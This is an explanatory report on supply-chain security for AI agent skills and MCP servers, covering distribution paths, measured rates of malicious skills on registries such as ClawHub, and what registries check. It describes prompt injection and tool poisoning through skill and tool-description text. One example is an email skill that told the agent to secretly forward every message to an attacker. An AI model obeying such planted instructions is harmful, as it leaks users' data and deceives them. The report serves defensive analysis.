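# Supply-chain security for agent skills and MCP servers: registries, automated scanning and version pinning

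## What are agent skills and MCP servers, and how do they reach an agent?

Supply-chain security deals with other people's code: who wrote it, who could have altered it on the way, and whether the copy on a given machine is the one that somebody checked. AI agents have widened the problem. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, using tools to read files, run commands or send messages until it finishes a task. The application that runs this loop, such as Claude Code, Cursor or GitHub Copilot, is the *host*. It controls what text the model sees and which of the model's requests go ahead.

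People extend a host mainly with agent skills and MCP servers. An *agent skill* is a folder of plain-language instructions, often with scripts, that the agent loads to do a particular kind of task. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools to an agent through the Model Context Protocol, a shared format for connecting agents to tools. Both often come from strangers through a *registry* (or marketplace), a public or private catalogue where authors publish and users search.

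*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) begins the history of agent skills and MCP servers with an earlier system, ChatGPT Plugins, which OpenAI ran from 2023 to 2024. Plugins ran entirely on the provider's servers, a typed manifest limited which requests the model could send them, and each one had to pass automated and human checks before the store listed it. MCP followed in November 2024. It was meant to spare developers from building a separate integration for every pairing of application and tool, and it had no compulsory review. Anthropic introduced Agent Skills in October 2025 for things that a typed interface expresses badly, such as a long procedure or a company's house rules, and released the format as an open standard that December. Several dozen products now read it. Each step made publishing easier but removed some of the earlier control.

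### Inside a skill

A small harmless skill for summarising spreadsheets could have this layout:

```
csv-summary/
├── SKILL.md
├── scripts/
│   └── profile.py
└── references/
    └── date-formats.md
```

and its `SKILL.md` could read in full:

```
---
name: csv-summary
description: Summarises tabular data. Use when someone shares a CSV file and wants an overview.
---

# Summarising a CSV file

1. Run `python scripts/profile.py` on the file.
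2. Report the row count, the column names and any columns with gaps.
3. If the dates look inconsistent, consult references/date-formats.md.
4. Leave the original file unchanged.
```

The lines between the dashes are metadata, and the rest is instructions. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only this file, with a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024, and doesn't restrict the format of the instructions. The skill's author can use an optional, experimental field, `allowed-tools`, to list tools that are pre-approved to run.

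Hosts load a skill in stages to save space in the model's context, the text given to the model as input. At the start of a session, the host loads the name and description of every installed skill, about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). It loads the full instructions when the agent activates the skill, and scripts or reference files only when the task needs them. So even an installed skill that the agent never uses adds text written by its author to the model's context in every session.

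According to Agent Skills' *How to add skills support to your agent*, most hosts let the model decide when to activate a skill by matching the task to the skill's description, though users should also be able to call a skill by name. The guide also advises hosts to exempt skill text from pruning when they shorten a long conversation, which is sensible for good instructions but keeps bad ones in context too.

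### Inside an MCP server

In the architecture overview from Model Context Protocol (2026), the host creates one client, a small connecting component, for each server. The client asks the server for its tools and receives a list of definitions. Here is one for an imaginary tide-table server:

```json
{
  "name": "get_tide_times",
  "title": "Tide Times",
  "description": "Returns today's high and low tides for a harbour. Use for tides, not for weather.",
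  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "harbour": { "type": "string", "description": "Harbour name, e.g. Whitby" }
    },
    "required": ["harbour"]
  }
}
```

The schema defines the format of a valid request, which here is one harbour, given as text. The *tool description* is a sentence describing what the tool does, which the model uses as guidance. The host merges the definitions from all connected servers into a single list for the model. When the model calls a tool, the host sends the request to the right server and adds the result to the conversation.

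The protocol's July 2026 specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), allows a server's set of tools to change over time, and the server can notify clients that have subscribed to such changes. The specification also requires clients to treat annotations, the optional hints about how a tool behaves, as untrusted unless they trust the server that sent them.

MCP servers can be local or remote. A local server runs as a process on the user's machine and exchanges messages with the host through standard input and output. It usually comes as a package from a public registry such as npm (for JavaScript) or PyPI (for Python). A reviewer can read the package and keep a copy.

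A remote server runs on its operator's machines, and the user never has a copy of the code. The example entry in Model Context Protocol's *Publishing Remote Servers* consists of a name, a title, a description, a version number and a web address. The version number is only a label, because the operator can change the code behind the address at any time, and nobody outside could compare the new code with the old. However, a remote server runs none of its own code on the user's computer. It can reach any data the model sends it and any accounts the user has connected to it, and its answers can influence what the agent does next. An author can also offer both local and remote forms under one registry entry and let the host choose, so two people who use the same entry may be relying on different code.

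### How a skill travels from author to agent

Suppose `csv-summary`'s author keeps it in a public GitHub repository. Its users then depend on the author, on everyone else who can write to the repository, and on how well all of them protect their accounts.

The user then installs the skill, perhaps after finding it in a catalogue. One installer, Vercel Labs' *skills*, is a command-line tool that supports 76 agents. It accepts a GitHub repository, any other Git address or a direct download link, looks for folders with a `SKILL.md`, and places them where the host will find them. The examples in its documentation name a repository or a branch but not a specific commit, so following them installs whatever the author has there at that moment. The recommended setup keeps one central copy and links each agent's folder to it, so a single update changes the skill for all of them. At this step the user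 relies on GitHub to deliver the author's files and on the installer to put them in place unaltered.

Some skills need no installation. A repository can include a skills folder, and a host may load its contents when it opens the project. The Agent Skills guide recommends that hosts do this only after the user has marked the project as trusted. It also notes that, by convention, existing hosts let a project's skill override a personal skill of the same name. Safety then depends on the project's owners and on the judgment of a user who may have considered only the project's code.

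In the next session, the host lists the skill to the model. When somebody shares a CSV file, the model loads the skill's instructions and sends the host a request to run `profile.py`. The user depends on the model's judgement and the host's permission rules. On an ordinary desktop set-up, the script runs under the user's own account and can read whatever the user can read. According to Red Hat (2026), a skill in a Claude Code plugin can invoke a command, which can call a script, which can reach an MCP server. Red Hat notes that the user consented to an install, but the user approved none of these links separately.

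### How a server travels from author to agent

A local server passes through more intermediaries. The tide-table author writes the program and, following Model Context Protocol's publishing tutorial, adds a field with the server's registry name to the package before publishing it to npm. The author then writes a short `server.json` file pointing to the package, signs in with a GitHub account and submits the file to the official MCP Registry. The registry checks that the names in the package and the submission match and that the name belongs to the account.

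The program stays on npm. The official registry, still in preview, holds only metadata, and Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* describes it as a feed for marketplaces, which copy its entries at intervals and may add ratings or checks. Host applications are supposed to read those marketplaces instead of the official registry. The user therefore trusts npm to supply the code, the official registry to link the name to the right account, and a marketplace to keep an accurate, current copy of the entry. A verified name identifies the publishing account but is no evidence about what the code does.

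Installing a server usually means adding a launch command to the host application's settings. Because that command runs someone else's program, the Model Context Protocol's security guidance requires any client with one-click setup to show the exact command in full and get explicit approval before running it. The guidance recommends a sandbox (a confined environment with limited access to files and the network) but does not require one. Without a sandbox, the server has the same privileges as the host application that started it.

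The host then starts the program, collects its tool definitions and gives them to the model. When a user asks about high water at Whitby, the model requests `get_tide_times` and the host passes the request to the program. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, so a host may run tools without asking. With a remote server, the user relies on the server's operator instead of npm, and has to trust that operator again with every call.

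### What differs from an ordinary software library

Running a skill's scripts or a local server means running a stranger's code, with all the same risks as installing a library. But a skill's instructions can also be harmful. A `SKILL.md` with no accompanying script can still direct an agent to do damage with tools the host already provides, and a check that looks only for malicious code will miss it. Li and colleagues attribute this to the format, which has no boundary between data and instructions, so everything in the file is an instruction.

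They rate MCP somewhat better on this point, because the model calls typed operations with defined parameters. Those definitions constrain the model's requests, but they constrain the tool descriptions it reads much less. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, a technical report from Tencent's Zhuque Lab, point out that the model treats a tool description as trusted context, so a malicious author can steer the model through its wording. The schema in the tide example stops the model from sending a malformed harbour value, but it doesn't limit what the sentence above it might persuade the model to do. Yang and colleagues see no analogue to this in traditional software, which slightly overstates the difference. Misleading documentation can also lead a programmer astray, but a programmer has time to doubt it, whereas an agent may act on a misleading description within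 seconds and with the user's access.

A skill's effect also depends on the host. Li and colleagues report that the same `SKILL.md` runs inside a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API but with full local privileges under Claude Code. Claude Code has since added modes that isolate files and network access, so Red Hat's statement that nothing there runs in a sandbox is true only of some configurations. Hosts also support different features. In Vercel Labs' compatibility table, 16 of 18 hosts support the `allowed-tools` field, but only three support hooks, which are commands that a host runs automatically at set moments. A skill that a reviewer finds safe on one host may therefore be unsafe on another, or under different settings.

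The format doesn't require a skill to make a binding declaration of what it needs, which any host could use to confine it properly. Li and colleagues argue that without one, neither a user nor an auditing tool can tell whether a given sandbox is tight enough. They base this on the specification and offer no measurements, but the argument is hard to fault. For example, `csv-summary` doesn't need the network, but the format gives its author no way to make a binding commitment not to use it.

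### Terms for identity and change

Names and version numbers are labels that somebody types, so they don't guarantee that the contents stay the same. A *content hash* is a short fingerprint computed from exact bytes; if any byte changes, so does the hash. A *commit* is one recorded state of a Git repository, identified by a hash. *Version pinning* means fixing an installation to one exact version, ideally by content hash or commit. Pinning only prevents changes, so it doesn't protect against a skill that was already malicious when it was pinned.

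*Provenance* is verifiable evidence of who built an artifact, how, and from which source. *Version drift* is any change after vetting, honest or malicious, that makes what runs differ from what a reviewer saw. Deliberately turning a trusted item malicious after approval is usually called a *rug pull*. A *scanner* is a program that inspects a skill or server and returns a verdict such as clean, suspicious or malicious.

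### Agent Plugins 1.0

Skills and servers often belong together. A *plugin* is an installable package that can hold both, along with parts meant for one particular host. Until recently each host had its own plugin layout, and authors kept near-identical copies for each. Agent Plugins 1.0, published on 6 August 2026, is an attempt at a common one. Kirschner (2026), in *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins*, writing for the steering committee, names its members' employers as Amazon, Cursor, Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel. Google joined as a maintainer the same day. The two example components above would fit into it like this:

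```
harbour-office/
├── plugin.json
├── skills/
│   └── csv-summary/
│       └── SKILL.md
├── mcp.json
└── com.example.client/
```

The manifest, `plugin.json`, needs only a name and a reference to the format version. Skills go in `skills/`, and `mcp.json` lists the servers, local or remote. A host must look for portable components in these places and nowhere else, so a reviewer at least knows where to start. The last folder is specific to one host, and other hosts ignore it.

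Reviewing a plugin's folder may not cover all the code the plugin runs. The Agent Plugins specification requires hosts to reject package paths that lead outside the folder, but these rules do not sandbox any process the plugin starts. The folder also doesn't have to contain the server's code, because an entry in `mcp.json` can be a web address or a command that fetches a package from npm at launch. Hosts must also give each plugin with a local server a writable data folder that survives updates, which the specification suggests using for installed dependencies and generated code. A hash of the plugin folder would cover neither the fetched package nor the data folder.

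Version 1.0 deliberately leaves out installation, distribution, permissions, sandboxing and any check of trust or provenance. Hou, Wang and Blount (2026), in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*, defend the omission on Google's behalf, arguing that a code editor, a command-line tool and a managed company platform have different obligations to their users and that one rule would suit none of them well. Kirschner leaves decisions about what to trust and run to publishers, provenance systems and each host's own policy. The omission is a reasonable way to get five competing companies to agree on a folder layout, but it means that malware can fully conform to the specification.

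Adoption is wide but incomplete. Kirschner lists VS Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex and Kiro as compatible. API Evangelist, a site that follows such standards, noted in August that Anthropic, which created Agent Skills, was on neither the steering committee nor the list of clients. Apache Magpie, a project that distributes skills, ships two sets of manifests because no single set works everywhere. Each vendor still has its own controls over installation. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) describes company-wide settings that block named plugins or restrict developers to approved marketplaces, with a separate allowlist for the MCP servers bundled with plugins.

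## How common are malicious and vulnerable skills and servers?

Published estimates run from about one skill in 600 to more than one in three. Much of that gap arises because some researchers count vulnerable skills, while others count suspicious or malicious ones. Headlines often treat these categories as the same. A *vulnerable* skill, whatever its author intended, has a weakness that could lead to harm, such as a script that prints a password to a log. A *suspicious* skill matches a pattern associated with attacks but may be harmless. A *confirmed malicious* skill is one that somebody has run or read closely enough to find evidence of intent. Estimates also depend on the registry and the date, because one attacker can upload hundreds of skills.

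### The same two sites, measured in two ways

For *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills in December 2025 from skills.rest and skillsmp.com, community sites that index skills from public GitHub repositories. They removed duplicates, near-empty files, non-English skills and dead links, then scanned the remaining 31,132. They used pattern-matching rules and text classifiers to select 12,847 candidates, and a language model to assess each one in context. They found at least one vulnerability in 8,126 skills, or 26.1% of those scanned.

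The paper's definition of a vulnerability covers deliberate malware, careless code and any pattern that could enable harm, because the scanner can't reliably tell them apart. Of all the skills in the collection, 12.8% (nearly half of those flagged) had only low-severity problems, such as a dependency not pinned to a specific version. Another 8.1% had medium-severity patterns, such as sending data to an outside address, which a legitimate skill may have good reason to do. High-severity patterns, including obfuscated code, hidden instructions and credential harvesting, appeared in 5.2%. Prompt injection, which is text written to override the user's or host's instructions to the model, appeared in 0.7%.

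The abstract describes the 5.2% as strongly suggesting malicious intent, which overstates the evidence. The team fixed the severity of each pattern in advance, so a skill that downloads and runs an installer rates as high-severity whether the installer comes from an attacker or a well-known software company. Reviewers read the 87 highest-risk skills by hand and found clear signs of malice in only 23. Security-testing skills also inflated the total. In a smaller categorised sample, the scanner flagged 67.4% of them, often for behaviour that a penetration tester needs. However, 7,353 skills had vanished from GitHub before the team could analyse them, and malicious ones were probably over-represented among those, which would bias the total downwards.

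A month later, an overlapping team returned to the same two sites. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, a USENIX Security study, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) first looked for suspicious skills using pattern matching and a language model, much as before. They then ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and recorded its network traffic and file access for up to 60 seconds. Two researchers independently reviewed every skill that triggered an alert. A skill counted as malicious only if both judged its behaviour to be deliberate abuse.

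| Stage | Skills | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| Collected in January 2026 | 98,380 | 100% |
| Matched a suspicious pattern | 4,287 | 4.4% |
| Set off an alarm when run | 762 | 0.77% |
| Confirmed malicious | 157 | 0.16% |

The last figure is 157 of 98,380 skills, or 0.16% (about one in 627). The earlier paper's 26.1% is about 160 times larger. Differences between the two collections could hardly explain a gap that large, even though the number of skills collected from skillsmp.com grew almost fivefold between the crawls. Most of the 605 skills that were flagged and then passed review were ordinary security tools, such as password managers.

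Liu, Chen and colleagues call their count of 157 malicious skills a lower bound. They re-examined 413 of the candidates that their test had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks that needed several sessions to appear. Scaled up to all the unconfirmed candidates, that adds roughly 80 skills and brings the rate to about 0.24%. A further 93.2% contained triggers that hadn't fired during the 60-second test. They didn't establish how many of those would do harm if triggered, but if nearly all would, the true rate would be closer to 4%. Nobody ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

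One publisher made 85 of the 157 confirmed malicious skills, all from a single template. Each impersonated a different brand and assured users that their credentials would never leave the machine. Without these 85 skills, the overall rate of confirmed malicious skills falls to 0.07%. They also account for the apparent difference between the two sites. The rate was 0.19% on skillsmp.com and 0.08% on skills.rest, but the skillsmp.com rate falls to 0.07% when they are excluded.

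About 70% of the malicious skills fetched and ran outside code, usually to steal data. About 10% manipulated the agent instead. One email skill told the agent to copy every message to an attacker and not to mention it. About 84% of the harmful elements the team labelled were in `SKILL.md` files, and under 9% were in scripts.

### ToxicSkills and its headline

Rates have been much higher on ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw. OpenClaw is a self-hosted AI assistant that spread quickly in January 2026 and often has access to its owner's messages, files and accounts. On 5 February, the security company Snyk (2026) published ToxicSkills, an audit of 3,984 skills, all or nearly all from ClawHub. At the time, more than 500 new skills were arriving each day, up from fewer than 50 in mid-January.

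Snyk's scanner reported at least one critical issue (prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download) in 534 skills (13.4%). Including less severe issues, it flagged 1,467 skills (36.8%). Snyk's researchers confirmed by hand that 76 skills (1.9%) were malicious.

Snyk's audit found security issues of some kind in 36% of skills. Its scanner detected prompt injection in 2.6% of ClawHub skills and in 91% of the 76 skills confirmed as malicious. The audit's headline contradicts these figures by claiming prompt injection in 36% of skills and 1,467 malicious payloads. The 1,467 total also includes skills that fetch outside content (17.7% of ClawHub), many of which are designed solely to fetch web pages. Someone could plant instructions in those pages, but the skill's author may have done nothing wrong.

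Snyk also says that a skill installed in the past month has a 13% chance of containing a critical flaw, but this would be true only if people picked skills at random from the catalogue. When Snyk scanned the 100 most-used skills on another registry, skills.sh, it found no critical issues.

The count of 76 has errors in both directions. *Technical Report* (2026), Snyk's fuller account, says the team lacked time to review every flagged skill, so the true number was higher. The count also includes a malicious skill again each time somebody republishes it under another name, and one account had produced more than 40 skills on the same pattern. *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, a later write-up by Snyk researchers Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, keeps the main totals but lowers the share of ClawHub skills with hardcoded secrets, such as passwords left in a file, from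 10.9% in the February post to 0.7%. The earlier figure matches the rate for suspicious downloads in the same table, so it may have been a copying error.

### ClawHavoc: 341, 824 and 1,184

On 1 February, days before Snyk's audit, Koi Security disclosed a large malware campaign on ClawHub. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov, working with an OpenClaw assistant, had audited all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace and classed 341 (11.9%) as malicious. According to The Hacker News (2026), 335 of these belonged to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

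The skills posed as useful tools, such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker or a YouTube summariser, but their instructions required the user to first install a prerequisite that was actually malware. SC Media reports that Windows users got a keylogger, which records what someone types, and Mac users got Atomic Stealer, which steals data from the machine. Fake installers are an old trick, but the attackers had moved it to a place where people expected to follow setup instructions.

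A single operation, ClawHavoc, accounted for all but six of the 341 malicious skills Koi found on ClawHub that week. The other six made up about 0.2% of the marketplace, which is close to the rate on the two GitHub-indexing sites.

Koi counted 341 malicious skills on ClawHub and Snyk counted 76 in the same week, but the two companies probably saw many of the same skills. Snyk's detector for suspicious downloads flagged 10.9% of ClawHub skills, close to Koi's 11.9%, as one would expect of a campaign built on fake prerequisites. Koi labelled the shared skills malicious, while Snyk used that label only for the ones its staff had checked by hand.

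In a 16 February update, Koi (2026) raised its count of malicious skills to 824, more than double its earlier figure. ClawHub had meanwhile grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share fell to at most 7.7%. The newly found skills included fake security scanners.

The figure of 1,184 comes from *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy. It counts every malicious skill known to have appeared on ClawHub up to that point, including those the operators had since removed. After a large clean-up, 3,498 skills remained. It would be wrong to conclude from these two numbers that a third of ClawHub was malicious, because the first includes deleted skills and the second doesn't. Koi's 341 covers only skills that users could install at the time of its audit, so it is better for judging a user's exposure on that date, while Antiy's total is better for judging the scale of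 the attack.

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) reported hundreds of actively malicious OpenClaw skills by 2 February. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, quotes a Bitdefender estimate that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the first weeks were malicious. In November, Pogorelec (2026) reported another count, from the security company Acronis, in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*. A total can't be converted into a rate without the size of the collection it came from.

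*MalSkillBench* (2026) helps explain why the numbers vary so much. It sorted 703 malicious skills from ClawHub by technique and found that they reflected a few large campaigns and covered little of the range of possible attacks. A registry's malware rate can therefore jump when one attacker runs an upload script and drop when a moderator deletes the account.

### Skills that leak credentials

A carelessly written skill can expose a user's passwords even if no attacker wrote it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, measured this separately from deliberate theft. They randomly sampled 17,022 of the 170,226 current and historical skills that skillsmp.com held on 12 February 2026. They filtered the sample for code and text that handled credentials, ran the remaining skills with fake credentials, and had three reviewers classify the results.

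The study found 520 affected skills, or 3.1%. Of these, 437 were vulnerable through negligence and 83 were malicious. The most common fault in the negligent group, accounting for 73.5% of its issues, was that a developer printed a key to the screen while debugging and forgot to remove the line. In an ordinary program, the key might go no further than a local log. But a host feeds a script's output into the model's context, so someone who can question the agent may be able to retrieve the key.

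The credential study found that 83 of 17,022 sampled skills (0.49%) were malicious. Because the sample was random, this suggests roughly 830 malicious skills on the whole site. The rate is higher than the 0.19% that Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed on the same site a month earlier, even though the credential study looked for only one kind of harm. Its testers conversed with each skill by hand, which may have revealed behaviour that a 60-second automated run missed. Including historical skills could also have raised the count.

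These leaks are hard to clean up because repositories get copied. Chen and colleagues found that secrets removed from 107 original repositories remained in more than 50 independent copies. One malicious payload had spread to 330 files in 70 repositories, under 15 skill names.

### The figures side by side

Two broader surveys put the ClawHub numbers in proportion. *MalSkills* (2026) describes a scan of about 150,000 skills from seven registries. The scanner flagged 620, and reviewers confirmed 400 as malicious, with some in every registry. In the largest survey, the security company ESET analysed about 900,000 skills and classed some 25,000 as suspicious and more than 3,000 as malicious, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026).

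| Measure | Source | Collection | What the count includes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | Snyk | 3,984, mainly ClawHub | Any security issue | 36.8% |
| Vulnerable | Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132, two GitHub-indexing sites | Any vulnerability pattern | 26.1% |
| Vulnerable | Chen and colleagues | 17,022, skillsmp.com | Negligent credential leaks | 2.6% |
| Suspicious | Snyk | 3,984, mainly ClawHub | Critical issue found by scanner | 13.4% |
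| Suspicious | Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132, two GitHub-indexing sites | High-severity pattern | 5.2% |
| Suspicious | ESET, in Expert Insights | About 900,000 | ESET's "suspicious" class | 2.8% |
| Malicious | Koi | 2,857, ClawHub | Koi's audit | 11.9% |
| Malicious | Snyk | 3,984, mainly ClawHub | Confirmed by hand | 1.9% |
| Malicious | Chen and colleagues | 17,022, skillsmp.com | Deliberate credential theft | 0.49% |
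| Malicious | ESET, in Expert Insights | About 900,000 | ESET's "malicious" class | 0.33% |
| Malicious | *MalSkills* | About 150,000, seven registries | Confirmed by hand | 0.27% |
| Malicious | Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380, two GitHub-indexing sites | Confirmed by running | 0.16% |

The four counts of malicious skills that aren't limited to ClawHub are fairly close, at between 1.6 and 5 per thousand. They used different methods, and all of them could miss well-hidden attacks, so a few per thousand is best treated as a minimum for early and mid-2026. Counts of vulnerable skills and servers differ much more, which is unsurprising because one study counts an unpinned dependency as a flaw and another looks only for leaked passwords. Scanner errors also affect every row, though less where people checked the results.

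Measured rates also depend on how researchers obtain the skills they study. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) draws on 35,878 submitted skills. Submissions are not a random sample of any registry, so any percentage from this collection would partly reflect who submits skills and why.

The share of listings that are malicious or vulnerable is also a poor guide to how many people are harmed. In August, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported on cloned skills that turned malicious after publication, including one family with 1.7 million downloads. One popular skill could matter more than hundreds that nobody installs. However, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate download counts.

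### MCP servers

These skill counts may not apply to MCP servers, which Liu, Chen and colleagues excluded because their architecture is different. Liu, Wang and colleagues cite early research that found 7.2% of servers vulnerable and 5.5% with *tool poisoning*, in which a tool description contains harmful instructions for the model. They don't give the number of servers or the method of detection, so it is unclear whether anyone confirmed the poisoned descriptions by hand. The 5.5% could therefore be comparable to the skill studies' suspicious counts or to their malicious counts, which can differ widely.

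Remote servers are difficult to survey because researchers can collect their tool descriptions and test their responses but can't inspect their code.

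## What do registries check, and what do they leave to others?

The operators of ClawHavoc published their skills on ClawHub as any other author would, so they did not need to break into anything. How well a registry can obstruct such a campaign depends on who may publish under a given name, what it stores, what it inspects before or after listing, and what it removes.

### The official MCP Registry

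The official MCP Registry mainly checks names. A server's name begins with a web domain written backwards, so the owner of example.com could publish `com.example/tides`, and a GitHub user called alice could publish `io.github.alice/tides`. Publishers must first prove they control the account or domain, by signing in to GitHub or passing a challenge through the domain's DNS records or website. To publish under an organisation's GitHub name, they must also prove they have a role in that organisation. According to Model Context Protocol, a fault currently prevents the usual sign-in from supplying this proof, so these publishers have to use GitHub's automation service or a personal access token instead.

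The registry stores only metadata, and each version's metadata is permanent. To change an entry, a publisher has to submit a new one with a new version string, and Model Context Protocol doesn't currently let publishers delete a server. The entry for version 1.2.0 should therefore read the same next month, but it may lead to a different program, particularly if it contains only the web address of a remote server.

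The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) registry checks names, field lengths and formats. It leaves code scanning to package registries, such as npm and PyPI, and to the marketplaces that copy its entries. Remote servers have no package for those registries to scan, so any scanning is up to the marketplace. Even with a local server, a scan designed for ordinary JavaScript packages may miss a harmful tool description, because in the code it is just text.

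Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware, illegal content, spam and servers that don't work. They deliberately leave up servers with security vulnerabilities, so a server with a known vulnerability can stay listed indefinitely. Anyone who finds a malicious server has to report it both to the package registry that holds the code and on the MCP Registry's GitHub page.

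When the registry's maintainers remove an entry, they set its status to "deleted" but leave its metadata available through the registry's API. Each marketplace then decides whether to drop the entry, and one that ignores the status will keep offering the server. Keeping the record lets marketplaces see that the maintainers withdrew the entry, which they couldn't tell from a missing record alone. The maintainers overwrite or erase metadata only in extreme cases, such as when the text itself is unlawful.

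Model Context Protocol launched the registry as a preview in September 2025, with no guarantee that its data would last (Model Context Protocol, 2025). It is still a preview, and its documentation warns of breaking changes and data resets. The registry's roadmap, first written in April 2026, gives no date for the general release of version 1 of the interface.

### What a verified name proves

Name verification in the official registry shows that whoever made an entry controlled the account or domain it was published under. It doesn't show what that person intends, how carefully they write code, or whether they are the rightful owner or a thief who has taken over the account. If a criminal buys a plausible domain and publishes a tide-table server under it, the check succeeds, as it should, because the criminal does own the domain.

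Namespace verification is still useful because nobody can publish under `com.example` without controlling example.com. This blocks the easiest kind of impersonation, though not lookalike names. It also lets a company allow one publisher and block the rest, and moderators who find one malicious entry can examine everything else under the same namespace.

Registries require very different kinds of proof from publishers. OpenAI, whose directory supplies plugins for ChatGPT and Codex, requires the most. According to its *Submit plugins*, publishers must verify a personal or business identity, and reviewers may reject a submission whose publisher doesn't match it. OpenAI also requires a domain check for any plugin that uses an MCP server. A verified identity gives the company somebody to hold responsible, which a free GitHub account may not.

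Anthropic has different rules for servers and plugins. It doesn't require proof of domain ownership to list an MCP server, which it calls a connector, in its Connectors Directory. The official registry is stricter on this point, even though it is lightly moderated and Anthropic's directory is reviewed. Anthropic's directory policy makes developers responsible for verifying that they control every domain and endpoint their software connects to, but this requirement is not a technical check.

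For plugins, Anthropic checks with GitHub that the submitter's account can write to the repository. This shows only write access, which even a junior contributor might have. If another organisation has already submitted the same folder, the portal refuses the later submission, and the real owner has to email Anthropic.

ClawHub mainly reviews claims to a real-world name after someone has taken it. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, the registry checks that a publisher has access to the ClawHub owner they are publishing as, so only someone with access to the `@openclaw` account can publish a plugin called `@openclaw/something`. This check doesn't establish that a newly created owner account belongs to the company or project it is named after. OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* explains that the rightful owner of a taken name can ask staff to review it, offering public evidence such as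 a domain, a trademark or control of the same name on npm. Staff can transfer the name, hide the listing, ask for more proof or decline, and an impostor may keep the name until they act.

After a ClawHub plugin's first release, its managers can tie later automated releases to one workflow file in one GitHub repository. They then don't need to store a long-lived token in the repository for those releases. This protects against some stolen credentials, but releases triggered by a Git tag still need a long-lived token.

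### What registries store

A registry that keeps its own copy of the files, as ClawHub does, can show exactly what it reviewed. OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works* explains that each time an author publishes, the registry creates a new version record that nobody can alter, with the files, a changelog and the scan status.

Vercel, the cloud company behind the `skills` installer, takes a much lighter approach with skills.sh. Vercel calls the site "a leaderboard, not a registry" in *Building a self-driving skills.sh leaderboard*. The skills stay in their authors' GitHub repositories. A skill appears on the site when someone installs it with Vercel's tool, which reports the installation if the user has agreed to share that data. Authors don't submit anything, so Vercel can't reject a skill before someone first installs it.

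Docker, which makes software for packaging programs in isolated containers, takes the opposite approach. To list an MCP server in the Docker MCP Catalog, an author proposes a change to a public GitHub repository, and Docker's reviewers approve or reject it. Docker then builds and signs the container image for every local server. An earlier version of the scheme, as Docker described it, let authors build and maintain their own images. Each image records the commit that Docker built it from, and anyone can check the signature against Docker's public key.

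The signature proves that the image came from Docker's build system and that nobody has altered it since. If the author put a backdoor in the source code, Docker would build and sign that too. The catalogue also includes remote servers, which run on their providers' machines, so Docker has no image of them to sign.

The plugin directories of Anthropic and OpenAI fall in between. Anthropic follows a branch or tag in the author's repository and publishes specific commits from it. OpenAI takes the whole package as a ZIP file. In both cases, any remote server the plugin uses stays under its operator's control.

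### Inspection before and after listing

ClawHub's checks have become stricter since the malware campaigns of early 2026. When OpenClaw announced its partnership with VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many antivirus engines, ClawHub scanned each skill after publication. It automatically approved skills that VirusTotal's language model classified as benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It also rescanned every active skill daily. OpenClaw conceded in the announcement that harmful instructions written in ordinary language wouldn't match any virus signature.

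New releases may now stay unavailable until the checks finish. OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes an audit that combines results from VirusTotal and the SkillSpector scanner with ClawHub's own risk analysis. ClawHub's analysis mainly tests whether a skill's name, description and requested access match its contents. For example, a weather skill has reason to request a weather-service key but not an email password.

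The resulting label ranges from "Pass" to "Malicious", and a separate risk level indicates how much power the skill has. For example, a legitimate publishing skill might get "Review" and a medium risk level because it can act through the user's account. "Pass" means the audit found no visible issue above low risk, and ClawHub hides low-confidence findings. OpenClaw tells users that a pass is not a guarantee.

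On skills.sh, the first installation of a skill triggers a review by Anthropic's model Claude, which reads the text files in the skill's folder and labels the skill safe or suspicious, with reasons. Later installations trigger another review only if the contents have changed. The first person to install a new skill, or a new version of one, may therefore get it before it has been reviewed.

Vercel's reviewing model flags skills that a user couldn't reasonably check, such as those with scrambled code or an unexplained command to download and run something. It doesn't flag forceful instructions or skills that read stored settings, because many good skills do both. This sensibly avoids thousands of false alarms, but it relies on users to read what they install, because a harmful instruction in clear English could pass the review.

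According to Vercel's *Automated security audits now available for skills.sh*, the company has since added audits by the security firms Gen, Socket and Snyk as a second layer. The results appear on each skill's page, and recent versions of the installer show them before adding a skill.

Docker (2025) says it uses two AI coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex, to check each new local server and each proposed update for risky or malicious behaviour. The agents attach a report to the proposed change. A critical finding blocks the change, while high and medium findings produce only a warning. At the time, Docker's staff were reading the reports, but the company planned to let most updates through automatically once it had tuned the system. The agents had found logic errors with security implications, but no malicious code.

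Docker also marks each server as coming from a known publisher or from the community. It reviews the code in both cases, so the mark indicates only where the server comes from.

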